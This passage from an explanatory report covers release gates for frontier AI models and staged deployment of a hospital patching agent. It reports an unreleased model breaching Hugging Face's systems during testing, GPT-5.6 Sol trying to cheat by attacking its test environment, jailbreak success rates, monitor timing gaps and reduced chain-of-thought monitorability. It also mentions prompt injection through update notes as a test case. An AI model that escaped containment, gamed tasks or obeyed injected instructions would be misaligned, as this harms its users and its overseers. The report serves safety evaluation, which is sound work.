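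OpenAI used the failures to build new tests and to train the model to behave better over long periods. It also began monitoring the whole sequence of actions and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. Sequence monitoring helps because single actions can look harmless. For example, an agent might read a configuration file, open a temporary account and copy a folder, and a reviewer might worry only after seeing all three actions together.

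OpenAI then restored access, again for a limited group. The gate worked in both directions, since OpenAI withdrew a permission based on evidence from real use and gave back part of it after making specific changes. However, OpenAI judged its own fixes, and the new tests detect the old failures but may not detect different ones.

OpenAI applied a stricter gate to Astra in August. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. This was a cautious standard of proof, since uncertainty alone was enough to stop that work.

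OpenAI also paused because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring had not been running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated the model's capabilities. If a developer chooses safeguards by estimating how capable a model is, an estimate that is too low leaves the model without safeguards it needs.

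OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time.

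The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

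On that timetable, an agent could keep going for about an hour, long enough to do a good deal of damage. The automatic stops that 日本時事新聞 described in November should help. But the 35-second figure starts from the order to stop, so it does not include the time people take to notice a problem.

Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of a run, enough that a company under competitive pressure might be tempted to monitor fewer runs.

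OpenAI has also proposed a gate on training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

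### The limited release of Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It also announced that the safeguards were now good enough for release.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. The developers worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so they made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. On that test, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

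OpenAI therefore split the release. Most customers would get Astra with its advanced cyber abilities restricted. A small group of "alpha testers" would get those abilities first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work. The company tried to separate users by purpose because people can use the same skills to repair a security hole or to break in through it.

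The case for release depended on two claims about safeguards. One was that criminals could not easily misuse the model. On OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But if every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Even then, the attacker might not succeed, because OpenAI also uses classifiers to block harmful requests, watches for patterns across conversations, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

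The other claim was that Astra would not launch attacks on its own initiative. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left them a tempting way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. How strongly Astra's result supports the claim depends on the number of tests. After 30 tests without an attempt, the true rate could still plausibly be almost 10%, and after 300 it could be 1%.

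OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks the released model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. This safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra's system card, OpenAI's published test results for the model, describes a substantial decline in how well people can monitor its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). The monitor can still check Astra's actions, but it has less warning of what the model is about to do.

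OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's abilities would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The monitor may also interrupt harmless tasks, including some long-running ones with no obvious connection to security.

In the same announcement, OpenAI named Daybreak Blue as the next group to get access, but did not state which results from the alpha testers would allow or delay that step. It based the release on tests it had already run, and said it would keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The alpha stage therefore limited exposure but was a weak gate. A stronger gate might have required, for instance, that testers complete a certain number of real repair jobs while outside attackers failed to get the same help from the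 restricted version.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to widen access. It sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026), and on 5 November it announced a product called GPT-6 Cyber, according to its *Safety* news page. This doesn't show that OpenAI released Astra too early, and it did accept delays in August. But OpenAI's own employees decided whether the safeguards were adequate, and the company stood to earn money from wider access. Even telling the government about the delay was voluntary, according to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

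### The customer's own gate

A developer's gate determines who can use a model and with which abilities. The customer then sets the agent's permissions.

Suppose a hospital buys access to a model that has passed every test in its developer's framework. The hospital could use it to summarise articles, or connect it to the appointment system and let it cancel operations. The model is the same in both cases, and the developer may not know about the cancellations, so the developer's decision to release the model is very little help in judging whether they are a good idea.

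The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research with a companion on managing agents, concludes that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, and that none of them can make agents safe alone. Its ten principles include validated deployment and least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task. For example, a hospital that deploys an agent can apply least privilege much better than the company that trained the model, because the hospital knows what the task requires.

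Developers keep some control after release. When OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If the monitor intervenes while a customer's own software is using the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops. Stopping the task is stricter and may be safer, since paid testers of Claude Code caught few of the dangerous commands they had the chance to refuse.

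The permissions a customer grants an agent can also invalidate the developer's assumptions. If OpenAI tests an agent in a sealed environment and a customer then gives it an administrator's password, the agent can do damage that was impossible in the test. Conversely, a cautious customer can make a fairly unreliable model safe enough by only letting it draft documents for a person to check.

### Whether more autonomy needs separate approval

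The three company frameworks mostly use capability as the trigger for their gates, although Anthropic's comes close to including authority too. None of them requires a new approval each time an agent gets more autonomy.

In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without help) into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would get more tests but would no longer automatically need stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that these abilities did not justify them.

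The current threshold for high-stakes misalignment applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive others. Because reliance and access depend on how people use a model, a model could cross the threshold without changing, for example if Anthropic gave it permission to edit the training code for its successor.

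Crossing this threshold does not automatically require a separate approval. Anthropic promises to describe the model's abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk in its Risk Reports. It recommends that all developers make a strong argument that such systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. It expects to make this argument itself but does not guarantee that it will.

OpenAI gives autonomy less weight. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes long-range autonomy a research category, so the company studies it without the formal thresholds that apply to cybersecurity. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties, does include risk tiers for loss of control. Google DeepMind checks whether models could undermine human control, which is also a test of capability.

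Schemes written for organisations that use agents, such as Zheng and colleagues' procedure at ExxonMobil, more often require separate approval for autonomy. Leaving that approval to the user makes sense when an agent handles a company's invoices, but it works less well when the developer is also the user, because the same company then trains the model, gives it access to the training systems and decides whether that access is safe.

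### Whether companies could share a limit based on perplexity

Each framework allows a company to change course because of its rivals, so a limit shared by several companies might be harder to abandon. The labs could agree on a limit to their models' capability, and any lab that wanted to exceed it would first have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They would need a common measure of capability, and perplexity is one candidate.

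Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. If those probabilities were all 1/2, its perplexity would be 2. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

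Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. A developer can calculate it early in training, before the model has any tools, and it usually changes smoothly, whereas a test of hacking skill may show almost nothing until a model is already dangerous. A number would also be harder to argue about than Anthropic's definition of "dramatic acceleration", if every lab used the same hidden text and adjusted for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

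The main weakness of a perplexity limit is that it could miss much of what a model learns after early training. Early training teaches a model to predict text, and reinforcement learning then teaches it to complete tasks. A lab could stop at the agreed perplexity and use its remaining computing power to train the model to hack better, which might not lower its perplexity. That would shift effort towards the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

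A lab close to the limit would want its model to score worse, so it could also game the measure. For example, it could leave out training data that resembled the test text and lose little of the ability that customers pay for.

Perplexity might still be useful as an early warning, with a low score leading to more detailed tests of what the model can do. The labs would then also have to agree on those tests and on who decides whether a competitor's safeguards are adequate.

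## What would the defence sequence look like for an AI agent?

Suppose a hospital buys an agent that finds and installs security updates on its 4,000 computers. The vendor has decided the agent is fit to sell, but the hospital still has to decide which computers the agent may change and when the agent needs a person's approval. The hospital could use much of the defence sequence to make those decisions.

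Hospitals have good reason to want such an agent. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, wants them to be able to secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months. It has committed up to $43 million to ten teams building automated tools for this, according to its *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*. Agents may already have the necessary skills. *SoK* (2026), a review of language models in security research, concludes that by November 2026 agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help. The evidence that agents can check their own patches is weaker, because it comes mostly from developers' reports.

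The hospital's agent only installs updates that software makers have published, which is easier than writing them. But a restart at the wrong moment could still hide a patient's drug chart from a nurse, and a faulty update could stop the pharmacy's program from opening. *AgenticVM* (2026), a system for managing security flaws, avoids much of this risk by recommending fixes and leaving people to approve changes to working systems.

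### Six stages for one agent

All the numbers here are illustrative. Nobody has established the right thresholds for an agent like this, and a large trauma centre might reasonably choose stricter ones than a small clinic.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Claim | Tester | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | Anything, on 60 copied machines with no link to the hospital | It installs updates correctly and restores a machine if one fails | The vendor, then the hospital's IT staff | 200 past updates, five runs each; all five runs succeed for 95% of them |
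| Shadow trial | Read the live list of machines and record what it would do | Its choices suit the real hospital | IT staff | Eight weeks; 95% agreement with administrators; no plan to restart a machine in clinical use |
| Supervised action | Update 40 office computers after a person approves each plan | Its updates work on real machines | IT staff, with the vendor's engineers on call | 300 updates, of which at most 3 need manual repair |
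| Operational test | Install routine updates on 300 ward and office computers without approval of each plan | The hospital is safer with the agent, run by ordinary staff | Outside testers | Typical delay falls from 30 days to 7; no interruption to care; staff stop the agent within five minutes in 9 of 10 drills |
| Review of conditions of use | Nothing new | The hospital may lawfully give it wider authority | A lawyer, a privacy officer and a clinical engineer | Written conditions, each with a named person responsible |
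| Wider authority | Install routine updates everywhere except on equipment connected to patients | The earlier results hold across the hospital | IT staff, with outside spot checks | Fewer than 1% of updates need manual repair |

### Tests in an isolated copy

The isolated copy contains duplicates of the hospital's usual machines, loaded with invented patient records. Building a good copy takes work because hospitals have so many kinds of equipment. Northeastern University, which leads one of the teams funded by ARPA-H, plans to build detailed digital models of devices across a whole hospital so that staff can see what an update would do before they install it.

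Testers can replay last year's updates, because the hospital already knows which ones caused trouble. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method for agents that map floods and fires from satellite images. Testers would give the agent the images available during a past emergency and compare its maps with those that analysts delivered at the time.

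The replay should include updates that the agent should not install, such as one that makes a scanner's software crash. Nine of the twelve published benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining a task. On one that did, the model with the best score on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the impossible ones. An agent could therefore score very well on benchmarks and still install updates it should reject.

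Each update needs several runs because agents don't behave the same way every time. If an agent got an update right in 95% of independent runs, it would get five in a row right only 77% of the time.

Testers should also check the machine instead of relying on the agent's report. Even that may not be enough, because *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that many failures appear only in the record of an agent's steps. For example, the agent might switch off the antivirus program, install the update and switch the program back on. The computer would look fine afterwards, despite ten minutes without protection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting such violations, as well as successful results, when deciding whether to release an agent.

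The stage ends when one fixed version of the agent reaches the pass mark, or when it damages a machine so badly that nobody can restore it. Testers can withdraw the agent's authority by switching off the copy.

### The shadow trial and supervised action

In the shadow trial, the agent records what it would install, where and when, while administrators keep doing the job. They don't see the agent's choices, because they might copy them and inflate the agreement rate. Someone also has to review the disagreements, since the agent may be right when it disagrees with an administrator who is three months behind.

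The live network contains surprises that the copy probably won't, such as a surgeon's laptop that has been offline since March. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a similar shadow mode. It recommends recording whether results stay stable across shifts and teams, which would matter in a hospital that runs all night.

A shadow trial can't show what happens after the agent acts. The agent never restarts a computer, so nobody learns how it would react if one failed to start again.

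Read access also carries some risk. Qi and colleagues describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that could let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The hospital's agent also reads outside text, such as update notes, so its login should give access to machine names and software versions but not patient records. IT staff would cancel that login and end the trial if the agent tried to change anything.

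The agent first changes real machines in the supervised stage. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) advises starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Updating office computers fits this well. Guidance on adopting agents from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and five partner agencies (2026) also recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding gradually, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

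An administrator approves a whole plan for each computer instead of every command, because users of coding agents seem to examine plans more carefully than single prompts. The hospital's software saves a copy of the computer's state before each update and limits how many computers the agent can change at once.

Microsoft has used similar limits on agents that repair its cloud network. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes five levels of authority, from giving advice to refining the agent's own procedures. If the agent fails too often on one type of incident, it automatically drops to a lower level for that type. If failures rise across all types, the whole system can go back to giving advice. The hospital could likewise remove an agent's access to laptops if it kept failing on them, but let it keep working on desktops.

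*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes that software should reduce an agent's authority automatically, but that a person must authorise every increase. This seems right for a hospital, because promoting an agent too late wastes some staff time, while demoting it too late could leave a ward without computers.

Supervised action ends after 300 updates, or sooner if the agent damages a computer beyond recovery. Before choosing a pass mark, the hospital should work out what it would mean for all 4,000 computers. Even three manual repairs in 300 updates is a rate that would leave technicians with 40 computers to repair after one update to all of them.

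### The independent test with ordinary staff

The IT staff have spent months on the agent by now and may want it to succeed, so outside testers take over. They could come from a security firm or another hospital, and should report to the hospital's board instead of its IT director. (Whether they stay independent depends partly on who pays them and who can overrule them.)

The agent's supervisors should be typical users, such as a night technician with the ordinary half-day of training. The vendor's engineers might recognise at once that the agent has stalled, while the technician might wait an hour because the screen still shows "working".

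The testers bring cases that the vendor has never seen. Old updates are poor test cases because reports of their faults are public, and the model may have learned about them in training. The testers could instead write their own faulty update. They could also edit an update's notes to include a hidden instruction to switch off backups, or hold a disaster drill in which the emergency department needs every computer.

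They test the whole system, including the backup software, the hospital's timetable and the phone line that nurses call when a screen goes blank. Testing the agent alone would miss some failures. For instance, the agent might correctly wait until the timetable shows that an operating theatre is closed, but the timetable might not include that night's emergency operation.

The testers can judge the agent on effectiveness, suitability and survivability, much as military testers judge a truck. It is effective if the computers get their updates sooner without disrupting care, and suitable if the night staff can run it. It is survivable if the hospital can keep working when someone attacks the agent.

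Ideally, the hospital would give the agent to a random half of the wards and keep the old process in the rest. Zhao and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for controlled comparisons in real operation. They examined 22 systems that use language models to help run computer services. Only two could change anything, and neither had evidence of that grade. The hospital's comparison would still be imperfect because all the wards share a network, so a failure in one could spread to the others.

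Any interruption to patient care ends the test. The technician on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking a manager or the vendor, using a control that the agent can't change.

### What a civilian legal review would examine

The review of conditions of use replaces the legal weapons review. It would look at authority to act, privacy, hospital rules, and liability.

A working login doesn't prove that an agent has authority to act. In *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors*, Brinsa (2026) describes an AI note-taker that joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital in September 2024. It got in without any hacking, through the calendar of a doctor who had left fifteen months earlier. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed the transcript to 65 people, 12 of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

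The reviewers would therefore check whether the update agent has its own account, who granted each permission and when each one expires. *CAGE-1* uses "standing" to mean the authority a person or agent has at a particular time. In its example, an uncontrolled agent restarts a production system because its login allows this, while a controlled agent first checks the rules on changes and asks for approval if the effect could be large.

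Tsipursky (2026) argues in *Why Hospitals Need Authority Maps for AI Agents* that hospitals should give agents responsibility deliberately. Many seem not to do so yet. Brinsa reports that in a survey of 250 American health care leaders by Imprivata, which sells login systems, 72% said AI tools or agents went into use without formal IT approval at least occasionally.

Even an agent that only installs updates could expose private information, because an error log or screenshot may contain a patient's name. The reviewers would need to know what the agent can read, what it sends to the vendor and how long the vendor keeps it. *Bots in charge* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports warnings that agents could expose health information and break laws such as HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy. The vendor's own tests may not be enough to show that the agent protects privacy. Huo and colleagues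 cite research on open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered requirements such as security, privacy and performance.

Sector rules matter most for medical equipment. A computer that controls an infusion pump may be part of a regulated device, and the hospital may be allowed to install only updates that the pump's manufacturer has approved. The reviewers could let the agent report missing updates on such equipment but not install them.

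If an update stopped a ward's computers and a patient came to harm, the hospital, the agent's vendor and the maker of the update could all blame each other. The reviewers can check that the contract specifies who pays for which failures, that the hospital's insurance covers changes made by an agent, and that the records would show what happened, though this won't settle every possible lawsuit. Like lawyers who review weapons, the reviewers need error rates for each type of machine and situation.

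The result is a set of written restrictions. The agent might be allowed to update ward computers only between 1 and 5 a.m., and only if nobody has used them for 20 minutes. Software should enforce such conditions where possible. If the agent failed to meet a condition, it would lose its authority until the reviewers had looked at the cause.

Reviewers should check privacy before the shadow trial starts, which is earlier than the table suggests, because the trial uses live data. The Pentagon similarly requires a preliminary legal review before it develops certain autonomous weapons.

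The hospital's lawyer could lead the review, with a privacy officer and a clinical engineer. A small hospital might share reviewers with others in its region or hire a law firm. An insurer could also do some of the work, and would have good reason to look for expensive failures. The vendor should supply evidence but not make the decision, because it has a product to sell and doesn't know the hospital's other contracts. It may be best for a regulator or hospital association to write a standard set of conditions, which each hospital then checks against its own equipment.

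Unlike a weapons review, this would cover several bodies of law enforced by different authorities. *CAGE-1* doesn't meet this need, since it expressly does not replace legal review or a privacy assessment.

### Wider authority, and where the match is loose

The trial group of 300 computers resembles low-rate production because it limits how many machines a hidden fault can affect. But the hospital could then give the agent access to all 4,000 computers within a minute, so it has to slow the expansion deliberately. It might add 400 computers, wait two days, add another 1,300, wait again and then add the rest.

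Software is also easier to recall. An army can't collect 400 faulty vehicles overnight, but the hospital can cancel the agent's login everywhere at once. Cancelling the login stops the agent but doesn't repair what it has already done. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals. The company withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

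A recall also works only if someone can take over the agent's job. Zhao and colleagues list loss of routine practice among the known risks of automation. The hospital could guard against this by having its administrators install some updates themselves every month.

Wider authority has no natural end, unlike the earlier stages. Zhao and colleagues want operators to revoke a promotion when the evidence, the agent's tools or its working conditions change materially, and to return the agent to shadow mode until it has passed again. The hospital could also let the approval expire after a year, so that keeping the agent would require a new decision. (A new version of the underlying model raises the same problem as a modified weapon.)

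### Which proposals people have tried

Several recent proposals resemble parts of the hospital sequence.

| Proposal | Closest part of the hospital sequence | Who sets the thresholds | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, "validated deployment" | The whole sequence, in outline | The organisation using the agent | A principle, with examples of related company practice |
| *CAGE-1* readiness levels | Isolated copy, supervised action and wider authority | The framework suggests minimum scores | No, its cases are invented |
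| Angelidis and colleagues' protocol for crisis mapping | Isolated copy, shadow trial and supervised action | The emergency service | No agent has formally passed the first gate |
| Khan and K S's gates for coding agents | Supervised action and wider authority | The researchers propose some targets | Only the measurements, on one developer's sessions |
| Malik's levels for network agents | Supervised action and wider authority | The operator | Yes, at Microsoft |

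The Singapore Consensus recommends release criteria that match an agent's autonomy, its abilities and the sensitivity of its work. The organisation using the agent would set the criteria, and outside evaluators would check whether the agent meets them in realistic conditions. The reasoning is close to that behind the hospital sequence, but the hospital would have to design the stages itself.

The crisis-mapping protocol is the most similar in structure to the defence sequence. An agent moves through benchmarks, replay, a shadow stage and supervised use before it gets limited autonomy on tasks where mistakes do little harm, and it is demoted if it fails. No agent has formally passed even the benchmark stage, because none of the twelve published benchmarks measures both repeated success and the ability to decline a task. Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current evidence supports only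 assistive roles in crisis mapping.

Khan and K S give more specific targets. Before coding agents could build on each other's work without step-by-step approval, at least 95% of the tasks they marked complete would need an independent check after the last edit. The sessions the researchers measured fell far short. Even reaching 95% would not show that the code worked, because their prototype records that a check ran but not whether the code passed. A hospital using the same measure could count an update as verified even if the computer had failed its test.

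The readiness levels, the crisis-mapping protocol and the coding gates all lack a separate stage in which outsiders test the agent with ordinary staff. This may be their most important difference from the defence sequence.

Microsoft's system provides the best evidence that such gates can work in practice. It resolved over 90% of incidents in common categories without human help. Fewer than 5% of its repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers.

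*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) gives the thresholds for a related scheme on the same kind of network. When an agent solves a new problem, the system records the steps. After at least 10 successful runs with no safety violations, among other conditions, the system can turn the steps into a mostly fixed procedure that uses the language model only to interpret information. After at least 50 more successes and a human review, it can remove the model. (Ten successful runs is a low threshold, since an agent that fails one time in ten would still succeed ten times in a row about 35% of the time.) Over eight months, the share of jobs handled by procedures with no language model rose from zero to about 45%.

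Demotion worked at least once, when a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and a fixed procedure could no longer parse it. The system brought the language model back to interpret the new format, then restored the fixed procedure after a run of clean results.

This promotion differs from the hospital's because Microsoft's most trusted procedures are ordinary programs, while the hospital would give more authority to the agent itself. The hospital could also use fixed programs for routine updates, which are repetitive enough to suit them, and keep the agent for unusual cases.

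The evidence comes from one company's account of its own system, with no controlled comparison. Malik advises other organisations to work out their own thresholds.

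## How much can a trial show about an agent that may be given any task?

A trial shows how often a system fails at the tasks in the trial. To predict how often it will fail in service, testers also need to know what people will use it for. That was fairly easy to predict at the hospital, where the agent only installed updates. A general-purpose agent might install updates, draft leases and reconcile accounts, and its developer can't know in advance how much of each it will do.

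### What a mission profile supplies

Operational testers work from a mission profile, which describes the tasks a system will perform in service, how often each one comes up, the environment and the adversary. For the Army's armoured vehicles, a profile might specify that crews will drive 70% of their distance on roads and the rest across country, in temperatures from −20°C to 45°C, against an enemy with drones and radio jammers.

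The testers can then choose trials in the same proportions, so that the average result is a fair estimate of performance in service. The profile also makes it easier to notice when the results no longer apply. If the Army sends the vehicles to the Arctic, anyone can see that the profile doesn't include temperatures of −40°C.

A general-purpose agent has no such profile. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, recommends the model for work including coding, scientific research, financial analysis and hardware design. How often it does each depends on who buys it. The environment is whatever software the customer connects, and the adversary could be anyone who can put text where the agent will read it.

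Developers have records of how customers used earlier models, but people attempt different tasks when they have a better model. If a new model is the first that can run a project for three days, the old records contain no three-day projects, so developers can't use them to estimate how common such projects will be.

Armed forces have the same difficulty when they buy general-purpose AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses, and recommends building tests around particular missions and regions.

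### What a run of clean trials can prove

Even with a perfect mission profile, a trial without any failures leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate.

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing at each task, and no trial affects another. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to know how large p could be without making that result very unlikely. By convention they often use 5% as the cutoff:

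(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show that.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
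| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.1, or one every ten days |

An agent could therefore pass 1,000 trials without a mistake and still fail 300 times a day once it handled 100,000 tasks a day. If it failed once during the trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would rise from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials. Testers would then need about 4.7 million trials to bring the limit back down to one in a million.

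Software testers can at least run many trials at once. If each took ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent would finish three million trials in about three weeks. Checking the results would be harder. A person who spent five minutes on each would need 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. An automatic checker would be much faster, but if it missed half of the failures, the true limit would be twice the one the formula gives.

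The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, that they contain the same mix of tasks as real use, and that the agent behaves the same way in both. The agent may behave differently if it can recognise a test.

### When users change what they ask for

An agent's overall failure rate can rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Suppose it fails at 0.1% of routine tasks and 2% of unusual ones, and customers give it 100,000 tasks a day. If the share of routine tasks falls from 90% to 50% over a year, daily failures rise from 290 to 1,050.

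| | Failures a day, 90% routine | Failures a day, 50% routine |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 90 | 50 |
| Unusual tasks | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 290 | 1,050 |
| Overall failure rate | 0.29% | 1.05% |

The rate more than triples, for much the same reason that the vehicle recogniser's precision fell when fewer images contained vehicles. If testers know the failure rate for each kind of task, they can recalculate the total whenever the mix changes. But a trial that copies the original mix measures the rate for unusual tasks poorly, because only 100 of its 1,000 tasks would be unusual. An agent that fails 2% of unusual tasks would complete all 100 about 13% of the time.

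An agent's success could itself cause this kind of shift. People who have watched an agent handle fifty simple jobs may well give it a difficult one next, just as experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often than new users do.

### Why copies can fail together

Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so an input that confuses one will probably confuse the others. Human employees share some blind spots too, especially if they had the same training, but they differ from each other much more than copies of one model do.

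Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each paying one invoice a day. On one day in 1,000, a large supplier changes its date format and every copy pays the wrong amount. The average failure rate is 0.1%, the same as if one copy made a mistake each day. The company could easily correct one wrong payment a day, but 1,000 at once might empty its account.

A trial would probably miss the problem. If the company tested all 1,000 copies for a week, it would have 7,000 results and a 99.3% chance of seeing no failures. The 3/n formula would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.04%, less than half the true average, because the formula assumes independent trials and the company would have only seven, one for each day.

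Repeating the same test has a similar effect. If testers run 50 scenarios 20 times each, they have 1,000 results but not 1,000 independent ones. A standard correction for this is:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 95 independent trials, so even if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%. Adding scenarios would help much more than adding runs of the same scenarios.

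Mistakes within a single task can also be related. Qi and colleagues note that a minor error early in an agent's work can lead to much more serious actions later. A second agent checking the work may not catch the error if both run on the same model. This could matter a lot for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic advertises as able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

### Benchmark scores and paid work

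A benchmark score comes from a particular mix of tasks, and a buyer's own work may be quite different. The Remote Labor Index is meant to be closer to real work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that people were paid to do and measures how often evaluators judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

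In November 2026, Anthropic published a table of scores on the index and many other tests. Two of the others, OSWorld and AA-Briefcase, are useful comparisons. OSWorld tests how well a model operates a computer. AA-Briefcase tests knowledge work, and its results include an Elo rating (a relative score, as used in chess).

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | AA-Briefcase rating | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
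| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 1785 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 1800 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 1669 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 1569 | 20.8% |

Fable 5.2 did well on nearly 90% of the computer test but matched the professionals on only about 40% of the freelance projects. Some of this gap comes from the freelance projects' stricter standard, since a client wants finished work as good as a professional's.

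More worrying, the scores don't rise and fall together. Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher AA-Briefcase rating than Fable 5.2, though Fable 5.2 is ahead when graders use a fixed list of criteria. On the freelance projects, Opus 5.5 scored about half as much as Fable 5.2. Fable 5.1 beat Astra on both other tests but did slightly worse on the index. A buyer who knew only the first two columns could not have predicted the third, even though Anthropic lists both AA-Briefcase and the index under "knowledge work".

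Anthropic produced this table to promote its own model, and the effort settings vary, so small differences may not mean much. The index also doesn't measure danger. A client who rejects a bad floor plan loses only time, but an agent that succeeds at 99% of its tasks could still do serious damage in the other 1%. The best score has risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, so these results may soon be out of date.

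### Driverless cars as a limited operating envelope

Driverless cars are probably the strongest case for approving a system within a limited operating envelope. Their job is hard but narrow, regulators can count the miles, and there are good records of how often human drivers crash.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits in three stages. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the current minimum distances for ordinary cars.

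| Permit | Driver | Where the cars may drive themselves | Test miles needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A safety driver in the car | Any public road in California | No set minimum |
| Driverless testing | None in the car | Within a stated operating envelope | 50,000 with a safety driver |
| Deployment | None needed for a robotaxi | Within a stated operating envelope | Another 50,000 without a driver |

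Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each stage. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs authorisation from California's Public Utilities Commission. An analysis for the State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and only six that had received a permit to test without one.

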